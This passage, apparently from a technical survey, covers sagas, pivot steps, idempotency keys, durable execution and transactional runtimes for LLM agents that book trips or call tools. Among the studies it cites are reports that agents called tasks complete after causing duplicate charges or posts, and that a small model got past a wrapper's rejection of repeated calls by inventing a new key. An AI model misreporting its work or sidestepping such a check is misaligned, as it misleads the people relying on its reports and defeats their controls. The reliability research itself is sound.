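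A saga gives up isolation, so other people can see and use the result of each step as soon as it commits. If T1 takes the last seat on the flight, the airline turns away the next customer. If the saga cancels the seat ten minutes later, that customer has already bought a ticket elsewhere, and the plane leaves with an empty seat. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham therefore require only that a compensation undo a step's effects semantically. It need not restore the database's earlier state.

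A compensation may also have to do more than reverse its own step. If another program marked the flight as full after T1, the compensation must remove that mark as well as cancel the seat.

### Compensation inside a transactional memory

Some transactional memories also use compensation. Ni, Menon and colleagues (2007), in *Open Nesting in Software Transactional Memory*, let a Java transaction contain smaller transactions whose effects other threads can see before the outer one finishes. If the outer transaction aborts, the system runs the compensation that the programmer wrote for each smaller transaction. For example, suppose a transaction adds *x* to a set stored as a linked list, another thread adds *w* behind it, and the first transaction then aborts. Restoring the old memory could remove *w* along with *x*, so the compensation calls `remove(x)` instead. Unlike a saga, the outer transaction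 keeps a lock on *x* until it ends, so other threads can't rely on *x* being in the set and later find it gone. The lock works because every thread uses the set through the same code, which checks the lock.

### Compensatable, retriable and pivot steps

Some steps have no compensation, and a saga as defined above can contain only one such step, at the end. Database researchers found a more general rule while studying transactions that span several independent databases. Many of these databases could not take part in two-phase commit, so one might commit its part while another did not. *A transaction model for multidatabase systems* (Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues, 1992) combined compensation with retrying to recover from such partial commits.

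Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava (2001), in *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems*, distinguish three kinds of step:

| Kind of step | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| compensatable | a later action can undo its effects in meaning | booking a room with free cancellation |
| retriable | certain to succeed after a finite number of attempts | paying money into an account |
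| pivot | neither compensatable nor retriable | buying a non-refundable plane ticket, which may be sold out |

A deposit is retriable because a bank account usually has no upper limit, but a withdrawal is not, because the balance may be too low however often the program tries.

Whether a step is compensatable depends on what other people can do before the program tries to undo it. Suppose a program moves $100 from account A to account B at another bank, and neither balance may fall below zero. The withdrawal from A is compensatable because the program can pay the money back, but the deposit into B is not, because B's owner may spend the $100 before the program tries to take it back.

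The transfer should therefore start with the withdrawal. If the withdrawal fails, no money has moved, and if it succeeds, the program can retry the deposit until it goes through. In the opposite order, the program might deposit $100 into B, fail to withdraw it from A because A is empty, and be unable to reverse the deposit because B's owner has already spent the money.

As a general rule, compensatable steps come first, then at most one pivot, and then only retriable steps. Zhang and colleagues credit Mehrotra and colleagues with identifying transactions with at most one pivot as the ones that can always either finish or be undone. A step that is both compensatable and retriable, such as adding an entry to one's own calendar, can go on either side of the pivot.

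### Why the order works

To check the rule, consider every point at which a plan could fail:

1. If a step before the pivot fails, every committed step is compensatable. The program runs their compensations in reverse order, and the plan is undone.
2. If the pivot fails, it has had no effect, and the program again compensates for the steps before it.
3. If a step after the pivot fails, it is retriable. The program repeats it until it succeeds and then continues, so the plan finishes.

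The program can always recover from a failure, by going back if it hasn't reached the pivot and by going forward if it has. An STM transaction passes a similar point when it becomes irrevocable, but it must keep other transactions from changing anything it has read, whereas this rule only restricts which kinds of step can come before and after the pivot.

The argument assumes that compensations eventually succeed and that the program can determine whether the pivot took effect. If the ticket request times out, the agent can't determine whether to cancel the hotel or send the confirmation.

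It also assumes that a retry doesn't contradict anything the plan has already used. If a model rewrites a failed step before each attempt, it might move a dinner reservation from seven to eight o'clock after an earlier step has ordered a taxi for half past six. The harness should repeat the same request, or repeat only steps whose results no other step has used.

The rule fails when there are two pivots. Suppose the hotel also sells only non-refundable rooms. If the agent buys the plane ticket first and the hotel turns out to be full, the agent can't return the ticket, and repeating the hotel request won't get it a room. Buying the room first has the same problem, since the flight may then be sold out. Sending both requests at once can also leave the traveller with only one of the two bookings.

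### Booking a trip

Suppose an agent has to arrange a visit to a client. It needs a room with free cancellation, a non-refundable plane ticket for $400, and an email telling the client when the traveller will arrive. A careless plan might be:

1. email the client (retriable)
2. buy the ticket (pivot)
3. book the room (compensatable)

Both neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order. The email can't be unsent if the ticket is sold out, and the room may be unavailable when the agent already owns the ticket. Reversing the list gives a plan that follows the rule:

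1. book the room
2. buy the ticket
3. email the client

Assume that the room is unavailable 5% of the time and the ticket 10% of the time, independently of each other, and that the email always gets through in the end. The two plans then lead to these results:

| What is available | Chance | Email, ticket, room | Room, ticket, email |
|---|---|---|---|
| ticket and room | 85.5% | complete trip | complete trip |
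| room only | 9.5% | a false email | the agent cancels the room |
| ticket only | 4.5% | a false email and a useless $400 ticket | nothing happens |
| neither | 0.5% | a false email | nothing happens |

The two plans succeed equally often, but the careless one misleads the client in 14.5% of cases, while the reordered one leaves no effects behind when it fails.

If the hotel offers only a non-refundable room for $200, the plan has two pivots, and reordering the steps can't fix that. The agent has to change one of the steps. It might ask the hotel to hold the room for a day, which splits the purchase into a compensatable hold and a payment that is retriable while the hold lasts. It might buy the flight and room as a package, which combines the two pivots into one if the seller guarantees both. Or it might pay extra for a refundable room.

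The refundable room is not always worth the extra money. If it costs $30 more, the traveller pays that on the 85.5% of trips that go ahead, or about $26 on average. If both purchases are non-refundable, buying the ticket first wastes $400 in 4.5% of cases, or $18 on average. A company that books hundreds of trips might prefer the occasional loss. The rule guarantees that a plan can always finish or be undone, but following it may cost more.

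Sometimes the agent can't follow the rule and still achieve the plan's purpose. If it must ask the client which day suits them, it has to send that email before it buys the ticket. This does little harm if the trip later falls through, because the agent has only asked a question, whereas writing "I will arrive on Tuesday" would be a promise. A mail server handles both emails the same way, so whoever classifies the steps has to consider the email's content.

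### Plans with fallbacks

A plan can include steps that break the rule if it has a fallback. Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues introduced "flexible transactions" for this purpose in 1990, observing that more than one database can often do the same job.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a travel agent's system pays for a non-refundable ticket from one of two accounts, then either rents a car or books a seat in a limousine. If the first account has too little money, the system tries the second. If no car is available after it has bought the ticket, it tries the limousine. This resembles Haskell's `orElse`, except that the system must compensate for any committed steps of the abandoned alternative.

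*Ensuring Relaxed Atomicity for Flexible Transactions in Multidatabase Systems* (Zhang, Nodine and Bukhres, 1993) defines a weaker form of atomicity for transactions that have alternative ways to complete. One alternative must commit in full, and the effects of everything else the system tried must be removed.

After the pivot, at least one alternative must consist only of retriable steps. The car and the limousine may both be unavailable, so a careful plan would end with an option that is practically always available, such as taking the bus. A plan can have two pivots if it has a retriable substitute for the second. For example, the agent can try to buy a non-refundable opera ticket after the flight, because the traveller can always spend the evening without the opera.

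An agent that replans only after a failure may have no alternatives left, so it should find a fallback before it reaches the pivot.

### Where compensation fails

A step may look compensatable when the agent plans it and turn out not to be. For example, a hotel might allow free cancellation only until 6 p.m. After that, the agent can't undo the booking without loss, and if it hasn't yet bought the plane ticket, the plan depends on a second irrevocable purchase. The agent must either buy the ticket or cancel the room before the deadline.

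A refund can also fail. The customer may have closed the card account, or the seller may have gone bankrupt. Zhang and colleagues assume that a compensation will succeed if the program keeps trying, but retrying can't get a refund from a seller that has no money. The program then can't finish undoing the plan, and a person has to decide what to do.

Even a successful compensation may cost something. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* gives the examples of a processing fee on a returned bank transfer and of goods that somebody has to ship back. These costs add up when an agent keeps retrying. The earlier twenty-step plan needed about 1.5 attempts on average. If it opened with a hotel booking that costs $25 to cancel, instead of an email, the agent would cancel about 0.5 bookings and pay about $12 in fees for each trip it completed.

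Compensation is weakest when somebody has already acted on the first step. A client who reads "I will arrive on Tuesday" may move another meeting to Wednesday. A correction sent an hour later tells the client about the change but doesn't undo the move. If the email contained a password, a correction doesn't help, and the agent's owner has to change the password.

Databases can limit this problem among transactions they schedule themselves by keeping other transactions from running between a step and its compensation. But Zhang and colleagues accept that each database's own users must remain free to see and overwrite a step's result before its compensation runs. An agent has even less control, because the airline's other customers and the client's calendar are outside its runtime.

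These limits appeared in business software long before they appeared in AI agents. Greenfield, Fekete and colleagues (2003), in *Compensation is Not Enough*, used a case study of electronic purchasing to work out what a company needs when it cancels a long-running order. The combination of error handlers and compensations that most workflow products used did not meet those needs.

### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to plans that language models carry out. In an ordinary saga, a programmer writes the steps, the compensations and the code that runs them. SagaLLM has language models generate all of these from a description of the task. It runs on top of LangGraph or a similar system.

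Their example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne for at most $5,000. People first agree on an itinerary, and SagaLLM then makes five bookings: the flight to Berlin, a hotel there, the train to Cologne, a hotel there, and the flight home. Each booking goes through the same procedure:

1. A separate validation agent checks the inputs and whether earlier bookings that this one depends on have succeeded.
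2. A booking agent makes the booking.
3. The validation agent checks the result, for example that the total is still within the budget.
4. If the result passes, the system records it as committed.
5. A coordinator records how to compensate for it.

If a check fails, the coordinator uses a dependency graph to find the affected bookings, compensates for them in reverse order, and replans that part of the trip. It asks a person only if it can't find a plan that meets the constraints.

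Besides compensations, SagaLLM adds independent checking and a permanent record outside the model's input. The record contains each step's inputs and results, the reasons for each decision, and the dependencies between steps. A model that has lost track of an earlier booking can look it up there.

The design creates a compensation agent for every step, without separating out pivots. The one for flights is supposed to cancel the reservation and get a refund. If both flights are non-refundable, the example has two pivots with three other bookings between them. A better order would be to reserve the two hotels first, then buy both flights as one ticket, and book the train last, provided that a later train would also work.

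Chang and Geng also promise that agents working at the same time will produce a result they could have produced by working one after another. Ordinary sagas do not guarantee this, and pairing each step with a compensation is not enough to provide it.

They tested the approach in March 2025 on four scheduling problems from REALM-Bench, using Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and GPT-o1 for comparison. Two problems required a plan, and in the other two the circumstances changed partway through.

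In one example, a family is preparing a 6 p.m. Thanksgiving dinner when the father's flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's new plan left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive, and moved dinner to 6:30. GPT-o1 met all the stated constraints but added half an hour for traffic that nobody had mentioned.

In another, a driver named Pat collects wedding guests from an airport. At 1 p.m. an accident triples the travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat set off for the airport at about 1 p.m., although in the original plan Pat had arrived there at 12:40. The model had in effect rolled back its own record of events while the car stayed where it was. SagaLLM's log is meant to prevent this by treating completed actions as fixed and changing only the rest of the journey. If Pat has driven for 10 minutes of a 40-minute trip and the delay affects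 all of the remainder, the new total is

10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes.

Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly. But GPT-o1's plan used the same arithmetic and got everyone to the wedding on time. They object that GPT-o1 did not check whether Pat had already passed the accident, in which case there would have been no delay.

The evidence for SagaLLM is limited. The paper describes individual schedules and lists capabilities, but gives no success rates over repeated runs. Newer models have also replaced the four in the comparison, so the older models' mistakes are weak evidence of what a current model would do without such a system. The tests involved changing schedules but no real bookings, so they did not show whether a compensation written by a model would get a refund. Chang and Geng leave the formal verification of such compensations to future work.

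## What happens when agents retry calls whose outcome is unknown

Putting compensatable steps before the pivot only helps if the agent can tell whether the pivot took effect. An STM always can, because it controls whether an attempt commits. An agent that asks an airline for a ticket may get only a timeout. It then can't tell whether the request never arrived, the airline sold the ticket but its reply got lost, or the airline is still working on the request. Retrying is right in the first case but buys a second ticket in the other two.

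### How often agents duplicate an action

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li measured how agents handle such unknown outcomes. Li's test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The agents get office tasks, such as charging three customers for an invoice and emailing the finance department, and each task ends with an instruction to perform every action exactly once. LIMBO disturbs one call in one of twelve ways and then checks a ledger of everything the services did. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, using a minimal harness and three that developers use in practice.

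Four of the twelve faults show where the difficulty lies. The percentages are the share of episodes with a duplicate:

| Fault | What the agent sees | What the service does | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lost reply | timeout | acts once | 0.5% | 18% |
| misleading error | server error | acts once | 8% | 47% |
| request still in flight | timeout | acts 90 seconds later | 56% | 70–71% |
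| double delivery | success | acts twice | 74% | 75% |

When the reply to a call is lost, a careful agent checks whether the call succeeded before retrying it. If the call was to send an email, for example, the agent looks in the Sent folder and doesn't resend the email if it's there. The frontier models nearly always checked first, but the weaker ones often didn't.

Checking before retrying also fails when the original request is still being processed. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to post a release announcement on LinkedIn, and the request timed out. It checked the list of recent posts and then posted the announcement again. The original post went through 90 seconds after the first request, and the agent reported the task as completed.

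All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the action still produced a duplicate, almost always on services whose listings are slow to update. For example, LIMBO's Sent folder can take two minutes to show a new email. If the service sends the email 90 seconds after the request, the folder may not show it until 210 seconds after the request. An agent that gets a timeout at 30 seconds and then waits the documented two minutes checks the folder at 150 seconds and finds nothing.

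With double delivery, the agent receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to check anything.

Agents duplicated fewer actions when they had no way to check the outcome themselves. On the one platform without a list of posts, the duplication rate was 13%, compared with about 30% for other actions that were unsafe to repeat. Frontier models that couldn't check usually asked the simulated human operator, who could see what had happened. When GPT-6 Sol was told that a safety layer in the harness would verify before any identical retry, it then asked the operator less often. Its duplication rate for requests still in flight rose from 50% to 71%, because the safety layer couldn't detect those requests either.

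Li also tested a harness that silently repeats failed calls, as many client libraries do by default. With that harness, the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

The agents rarely reported the problem. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent said the task was complete, so a person relying on its report would not have looked for a second charge.

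### Why checking cannot be enough

Li proves that no amount of checking can eliminate the failures with requests in flight unless there is a limit on how long a request can stay in flight, so these failures are not just a weakness of current models. Suppose an agent sends an email through a service without idempotency keys, and the request times out. The request may never have arrived, or it may be waiting in a queue and the service will send the email later.

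1. In the first world, the email goes out only if the agent sends it again. An agent that always completes this task must do so within some time, say ten minutes.
2. In the second world, suppose the original request waits in the queue for an hour. During the first ten minutes, the Sent folder looks the same as in the first world.
3. The agent can act only on what it observes, so it does the same in both worlds and sends the email again within ten minutes.
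4. After an hour, the original request goes through as well, and the recipient has two emails.

Even if the agent waits more than ten minutes, a longer delay can still lead to a duplicate email. An agent that never resends the email avoids the duplicate, but the recipient gets nothing if the first attempt failed.

An agent can avoid this difficulty if it knows a time limit. If a request can take effect at most Δ seconds after the agent sends it, and listings lag by at most λ seconds, the agent can wait Δ + λ seconds after sending the request and then check the listing once. In the Sent folder example, the wait is 90 + 120 = 210 seconds. But few services publish such a limit.

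Li measured how waiting affects accuracy and episode length. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a harness that assumed delays of at most two minutes got 99% of episodes right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that assumed a maximum of one hour got only 84% right, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes.

### Why idempotency keys are enough

An idempotency key lets an agent retry a request without finding out what happened to the first attempt. The agent chooses a key before that attempt and sends the same request with the same key until it gets an answer. This works if the service carries out the request at most once per key and answers any repeat with the original result.

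1. The action happens at most once. The original request, the retries and any copies made by the network all carry the same key, so the service carries out whichever arrives first and ignores the rest.
2. The action happens at least once, because the agent keeps sending until the service confirms it.

Together, these mean that the request is carried out exactly once, whatever order the copies arrive in. If a request contains several actions, such as adding ten rows to a database, the service must also resume where it stopped instead of starting again. This holds if the service eventually answers and keeps the key for as long as a copy of the request could still arrive.

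In LIMBO's normal version, only billing and one social media platform accept keys. Li also ran a version in which every action that is unsafe to repeat accepts a key. The tool descriptions mentioned the new option, and agents used it in 98% of episodes. The duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

The remaining duplicates came from agents that used keys wrongly. Li examined the cases where an agent repeated a request that was still in flight:

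| Key on the repeated request | Cases | Share with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| same key as the original | 432 | 0% |
| original had no key | 56 | 68% |
| new key | 2 | 100% |

A service can't match a retry to the first attempt unless both carry the same idempotency key. The agent must therefore include a key in its first attempt at every action it might retry. The key also prevents duplicates when a single request is delivered twice.

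Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, looked at the decision itself. They consider a retry justified if it carries the original valid key, or if reliable evidence shows that the first attempt has ended without effect and can't take effect later. An empty search result is not such evidence. The table gives the number of times the action happens if the agent searches, finds nothing, and then makes one choice:

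| Agent's choice | First attempt never ran | Still running | Ran, but not visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| retry with a changed key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that retries with a changed idempotency key may avoid duplicating the action only because the first call happened not to take effect. A benchmark that scores only the result would then count the agent's choice as correct.

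Liu and colleagues also found that a misleading label can lead a model to choose the wrong key. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of three related models, the valid key and a second, invalid one. Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", compared with 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". The other two models chose correctly every time. The study used only four software tasks, so its results are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

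A runtime can also prevent duplicates and still be unable to tell whether the action happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent runtime after an action took effect but before the runtime recorded its success. One version logged each action before starting it and did not repeat any whose record was incomplete. It produced no duplicates, but it could not determine the outcome after any of the 100 crashes. The full version queried the service for the outcome and could then complete its record. It handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as a version with no safeguards.

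### When an old attempt arrives after newer work

Many tools don't accept idempotency keys but are described as safe to repeat. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's author label it idempotent. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026) tests whether an agent can rely on this label when it retries.

Suppose operation A sets a number to 10 and operation B sets it to 20. Setting the number to 10 twice leaves 10, so A is idempotent. With a semicolon for "then", this is

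A; A = A.

Now the first attempt at A gets stuck on the way:

| Step | Event | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the agent sends A and gets a timeout | 0 |
| 2 | the agent retries A and succeeds | 10 |
| 3 | the agent sends B and succeeds | 20 |
| 4 | the first attempt at A arrives | 10 |

The agent intended A; B, which leaves 20. The service carried out A; B; A, which leaves 10, even though it had confirmed B. To retry A safely before going on to B, the agent also needs

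A; B; A = A; B.

Li calls this condition retry absorption. It holds if A and B each write a value only when the field is still empty. Once A writes 10, B and any late copy of A do nothing. The condition fails if B instead deletes the value, because a late copy of A then restores it. Something similar happened with a real Git tool, where a late `git add` staged a change again after `git reset` had unstaged it.

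A harness can check each later operation against A separately. If A is idempotent and both B₁ and B₂ absorb a late A, then so does the sequence of the two:

A; B₁; B₂; A = A; B₁; A; B₂; A = A; B₁; A; B₂ = A; B₁; B₂

The first step inserts an A after B₁, where it has no effect. The second removes the A after B₂, and the third removes the inserted A. The same argument holds for any number of later operations.

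This assumes that each operation happens in one step. MCP's reference tool for writing files is labeled idempotent, but it overwrites a file in two steps, first emptying it and then writing the new text. In Li's test, the first attempt opened the file and stalled, and a retry wrote the text and reported success. The first attempt then resumed and emptied the file. Anyone who read the file at that moment found it empty, although the retry had already reported success to the agent. Finally, the first attempt wrote the same text again, so a test that checked only the final file would have passed.

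The empty file appeared in all three runs without protection, but in none of the three runs where the harness waited for the first attempt to finish before confirming anything.

Waiting works only if the reply eventually comes. In 27 further checks, the service completed the first attempt but its reply never reached the agent. Li compared three rules on nine checks each:

| Rule | Correct | Wrong result | Unfinished |
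|---|---|---|---|
| retry and carry on | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| carry on only if later work absorbs a late retry | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| wait for the original reply | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Under the second rule, agents finished every task that they finished correctly under the first, and they stopped in the three cases where a late retry could have overwritten newer work. To apply the rule, someone has to describe what each tool does in enough detail for a program to check. Li wrote these descriptions by hand.

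The sample is small. Li picked six tools from four software repositories, could run only five of them, and did all the tests on one Windows computer with no language model making decisions. The tests show that these failures can happen but don't measure how common they are.

### Durable execution

If the agent's own program crashes, it may also lose track of which calls it has made. Systems for durable execution save this information so that another computer can continue the work. Temporal, for example, divides a program into a workflow, which decides what to do next, and activities, which do things such as calling a payment service. It saves the result of each activity in a log. After a crash, it works like this:

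1. Temporal starts the workflow's code again from the beginning.
2. When the code reaches an activity that has a recorded result, Temporal returns that result without running the activity.
3. When the code reaches an activity with no recorded result, Temporal runs it.

Temporal's log leaves the same gap as the outbox. If the program crashes after charging a card but before saving the result, Temporal finds no result in the log and charges the card again.

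Temporal's *Activity Definition* warns of this double charge and recommends an idempotency key that combines the workflow run's ID with the activity's ID. The key stays the same when Temporal retries the activity and is different for every other workflow, but the payment service still has to check it.

A LangGraph program consists of nodes, each of which may do several things. According to *Durable execution*, part of LangChain's documentation for LangGraph, a resumed program starts again at the beginning of the node where it stopped, so it can repeat several actions. If the node had already charged a card, it charges the card again, unless the programmer put the charge in a separate "task" whose result LangGraph had saved.

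An agent can repeat an action even without a crash. LangGraph can pause a node to wait for a person's approval, and LangChain notes that the code before the pause runs again when the node resumes. A node that emails a manager "Please approve this order" and then pauses will send the email again after the manager answers.

LangGraph also lets developers resume from an earlier checkpoint. LangChain's *use time travel* describes this as replay, but the model calls and service requests after the checkpoint run again and may give different results.

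In LlamaIndex, another agent framework, an interrupted step also starts again from the top, according to its guide *durable workflows*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, restarts interrupted steps by default too, but recommends a different setting for card charges and one-off text messages. With that setting on and retries off, a step runs at most once, so a customer can't pay twice. After a crash, though, somebody may have to find out whether the customer paid at all.

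*Nexus*, a system for running agents on several kinds of device, provides a small comparison. *Nexus* (2026) reports 24 runs of a six-step task, in which the agent crashed just after the third step had taken effect. Each of four configurations ran the task six times and should have produced 36 effects:

| Configuration | Effects | Too many |
|---|---|---|
| no log | 54 | 18 |
| two configurations with a log but no working keys | 84 together | 12 |
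| log, and a service that checks keys | 36 | 0 |

Without a log, the agent repeated all three completed steps in every run. The log kept the agent from repeating the first two, but it couldn't show whether the third had happened. In one of the two configurations without working keys, the runtime stopped at this point and continued only when the caller told it to retry.

*Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) describes a runtime that records each attempt before sending the request. If the runtime finds an attempt without a result after a crash, by default it raises an error and waits for a person to decide what to do. This prevents a silent duplicate but halts the work until the person responds.

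### Why the request has to stay the same

Replay works only if the program makes the same decisions as before. Suppose a log contains a hotel confirmation followed by a plane ticket. If the restarted program asks for the ticket first, the first recorded result doesn't match the request. Temporal therefore requires workflow code to be deterministic, including any LangGraph nodes that run inside the workflow, as Temporal's *LangGraph integration* explains.

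A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a model call has to run as an activity whose result Temporal records. Temporal gives model calls as an example of work whose results are worth saving. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes logging every model output and tool response in multi-agent systems. After a crash, the runtime reads the model's earlier decision from the log and sends the same request with the same key.

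As in the output commit problem, the runtime must save a decision before acting on it. If the runtime crashes while the model is still writing, no request has gone out, and the model can safely write something different. In ten runs, Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to a checkpoint before an action, so that the model had to write its request again. All ten runs duplicated the action, while none of the ten runs without a restore did.

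An agent that retries a call with an unknown outcome can't safely change the call, because the first version may have gone through. Software transactional memory doesn't have this problem, since an aborted attempt leaves no effects and the rerun can therefore take a different path.

Recording the model's output doesn't help if the model responds to a timeout by generating a new tool call. In Temporal, that call would normally be a new activity with a new ID, and so a new idempotency key.

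In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied a common case of this in recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for agents that write code. An agent's code might add a product to a shopping cart, create an address and then fail on the next line. Both changes have already happened, but the agent often rewrites the whole block and runs it again. In 1,897 blocks that failed after at least one such change, agents issued the earlier changes again 71% of the time.

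Repeating a change isn't always harmful, so Trofimov and Novikov examined a sample more closely. In 30 of the 143 cases where the database showed that the failed code had changed something, the agent's recovery did harm. Adjusted for how they chose the sample, the rate is about one in four. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. The rate may be different for current agents, because most of the runs came from older models and one small model accounted for over half of the 143 cases.

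### Who should choose the key

If the model chooses the key, it may choose a new one for the same action. Trofimov and Novikov tested this in 17 episodes with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The agent did harm in 6 episodes without keys, in 5 with a wrapper that checked the model's keys, and in 7 when the wrapper also blocked calls that bypassed it. In a further test, the wrapper used preset keys for the calls that had already run and rejected three attempts to repeat them, but the model got past all three rejections by choosing a new key. LIMBO's results suggest that stronger models do better, but Trofimov and Novikov cite another study in which agents changed the key in 29 of 66 recoveries.

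The harness could instead calculate the key from the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* combines the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the current time period into one key. An identical retry in the same period gets the same key. But if the model rewords "Your order number is 41" as "Your order is number 41", the key changes and the customer gets both emails.

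A retry with identical content can also get a new key if it falls into a later time period than the original. If each period lasts ten minutes and the retry comes 30 seconds after the original, this happens with probability 30/600, or 5%. Longer periods make this rarer, but they also block more requests that the agent intends to repeat.

Trofimov and Novikov estimated how often keys calculated from the content alone would miss harmful actions and how often they would match necessary ones. Depending on how strict the comparison was, the keys would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. They would also have matched at least 250 actions that the agents needed to take. For example, an agent that empties its cart after a rejected order has to add the same product again for the next order. A harness that treated this as a duplicate would leave the product out.

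Li suggests that the harness give each intended action one key and replace any other key that the model supplies on a retry. This works if the harness can identify which requests are for the same action. Doing so is easy when the harness repeats a call after a crash, but harder when the model has rewritten the email or the plan. Two $20 charges to the same customer may be one purchase and a mistaken retry, or two purchases.

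Even perfect keys would not have prevented the other third of the harmful recoveries in AppWorld. Some agents emptied a cart the user had filled before the task began, and others ordered a product nobody had asked for. These were new actions, so a service that checks keys would have carried them out.

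## Agent runtimes that hold back or undo tool effects

An idempotency key prevents duplicate emails, but an agent can still send one it shouldn't, such as an email announcing a visit before the agent finds out that the flight is full. To prevent this, a runtime has to control when a tool's effects happen as well as how often. Several research systems from 2026 do this by putting a program, built mostly from older techniques, between the agent and its tools.

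### Three classes of effects in Atomix

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, start with an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight falls through, the agent can cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't take back the email. Atomix therefore treats the steps differently. Every tool call passes through an adapter, a short piece of code that a programmer writes for each tool. The adapter declares which resources the call uses and which class its effect belongs to:

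| Class | Example | When the tool runs | What Atomix does after an abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| reversible | changing a database row, booking a refundable room | immediately | runs the compensation |
| bufferable | writing a local file | at commit | discards the stored call |
| irreversible-gated | sending an email, transferring money | at commit | discards the stored call |

The irreversible-gated class reuses Gray's treatment of real actions, which the database only logs until the transaction commits. The reversible class follows the saga, running compensations in reverse order.

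Atomix runs some tool calls immediately because the agent often needs their results to continue. For example, a hotel booking runs at once and returns the hotel's real confirmation, which the agent can use in its next step. But as in a saga, outsiders can see the booking before the plan commits.

An optional fourth class covers payment services that check idempotency keys. These calls also run immediately, but they have no compensation of their own, so somebody still has to refund the charge if the plan aborts.

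### Open, seal, check and settle

A transaction in Atomix goes through four stages:

1. Open: the agent calls tools. Atomix gives each call an epoch, a number that rises over time, and records which resources the call reads or may change. For each resource, it also notes the current version number.
2. Seal: once all the transaction's calls have finished, the harness declares the list of reads and effects complete. If another call then tries to join the transaction, Atomix aborts it.
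3. Frontier check: Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive.
4. Settle: Atomix checks that the transaction's reads are still current and runs any extra check the programmer has supplied. If everything passes, it releases the held calls and accepts the reversible ones as final. Otherwise it discards the held calls and compensates for the reversible ones.

The seal is necessary because an agent chooses its calls as it runs. In Atomic RMI 2, programmers listed a transaction's objects before it started, so the system could order transactions from the beginning. In Atomix, the list is complete only at the end.

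### The commit rule

For each resource *r*, Atomix keeps a number called the frontier. The harness may raise frontier(*r*) to a value only when every transaction on *r* with a lower epoch has committed or aborted. A transaction's own epoch, *e*(*T*), is the highest epoch among its reads and effects. A sealed transaction *T* may commit only if

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that it used.

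For example, agent A changes the delivery address of order 41 while agent B emails Ann to confirm the address:

| Epoch | Agent | Call |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | reads order 41, version 12 |
| 4 | B | reads order 41, version 12, with the address Elm Street |
| 5 | A | changes the address to Oak Street |
| 6 | B | emails Ann "Your lamp is going to Elm Street"; Atomix holds the email |

Both transactions are now sealed, with *e*(A) = 5 and *e*(B) = 6. Suppose that all older work on order 41 has finished, so the order's frontier is 5, and that the frontier of Ann's mailbox is 6.

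- A used only order 41. Since 5 ≥ 5, A may commit.
- B used the mailbox and order 41. The mailbox passes, since 6 ≥ 6, but order 41 does not, since 5 < 6. B has to wait.

When A commits, order 41 moves to version 13 and the harness raises its frontier to 6. B now satisfies the rule, but its version check fails because it read version 12. Atomix aborts B, discards the email and reruns the transaction, which reads Oak Street and sends Ann the right address.

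Atomix needs both checks. If it checked only versions, B could settle before A, while order 41 was still at version 12, and Ann would get the false email. If it checked only frontiers, B would wait for A but still send the old address.

The version check descends from the validation phase that Kung and Robinson proposed in 1981. The frontier comes from stream-processing systems, which use a similar marker, called a watermark, to establish that all earlier records have arrived.

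Mohammadi and colleagues tested the combination with four agents changing the same retail orders. Atomix committed no conflicting changes, but without the version check it committed almost five per run. Replacing the separate frontiers with a single global one was equally safe but much slower. With 64 agents working on different orders, each task waited an average of 2.4 seconds under the global frontier, compared with no measurable wait when every order had its own.

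Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that a version check also reacts to harmless changes. If someone adds a gift note to order 41, the version number rises and B has to rerun, which requires another call to the model, even though the address in its email was correct. If B had also booked a courier, the abort would cancel that booking too, perhaps for a fee.

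The commit rule works only if the harness raises the frontiers at the right time. When Mohammadi and colleagues had the harness raise them too early, transactions committed out of order in all 200 trials. When the harness never raised them, all 200 trials got stuck.

### The "queued" reply

An agent that calls `send_email` under Atomix gets an immediate reply that the email is queued. The agent can then continue its plan, and the harness reports at the end whether the transaction committed.

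The reply is accurate, but the agent must interpret it correctly. If the agent tells the user "I have emailed Ann" and the transaction then aborts, the statement is false. If the agent checks the Sent folder, as careful agents do after a timeout, it will find nothing there and might queue a second email. An STM avoids this confusion by checking the transaction's own log first, so a transaction's reads always reflect its own writes.

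The reply also can't contain anything from the mail server, because the server hasn't received the message yet. This rarely matters for an email, but an agent that needs a bank transfer's reference number for its next step has the same problem as the shop that had to ask its supplier a question before it could commit.

### Recovery from injected faults

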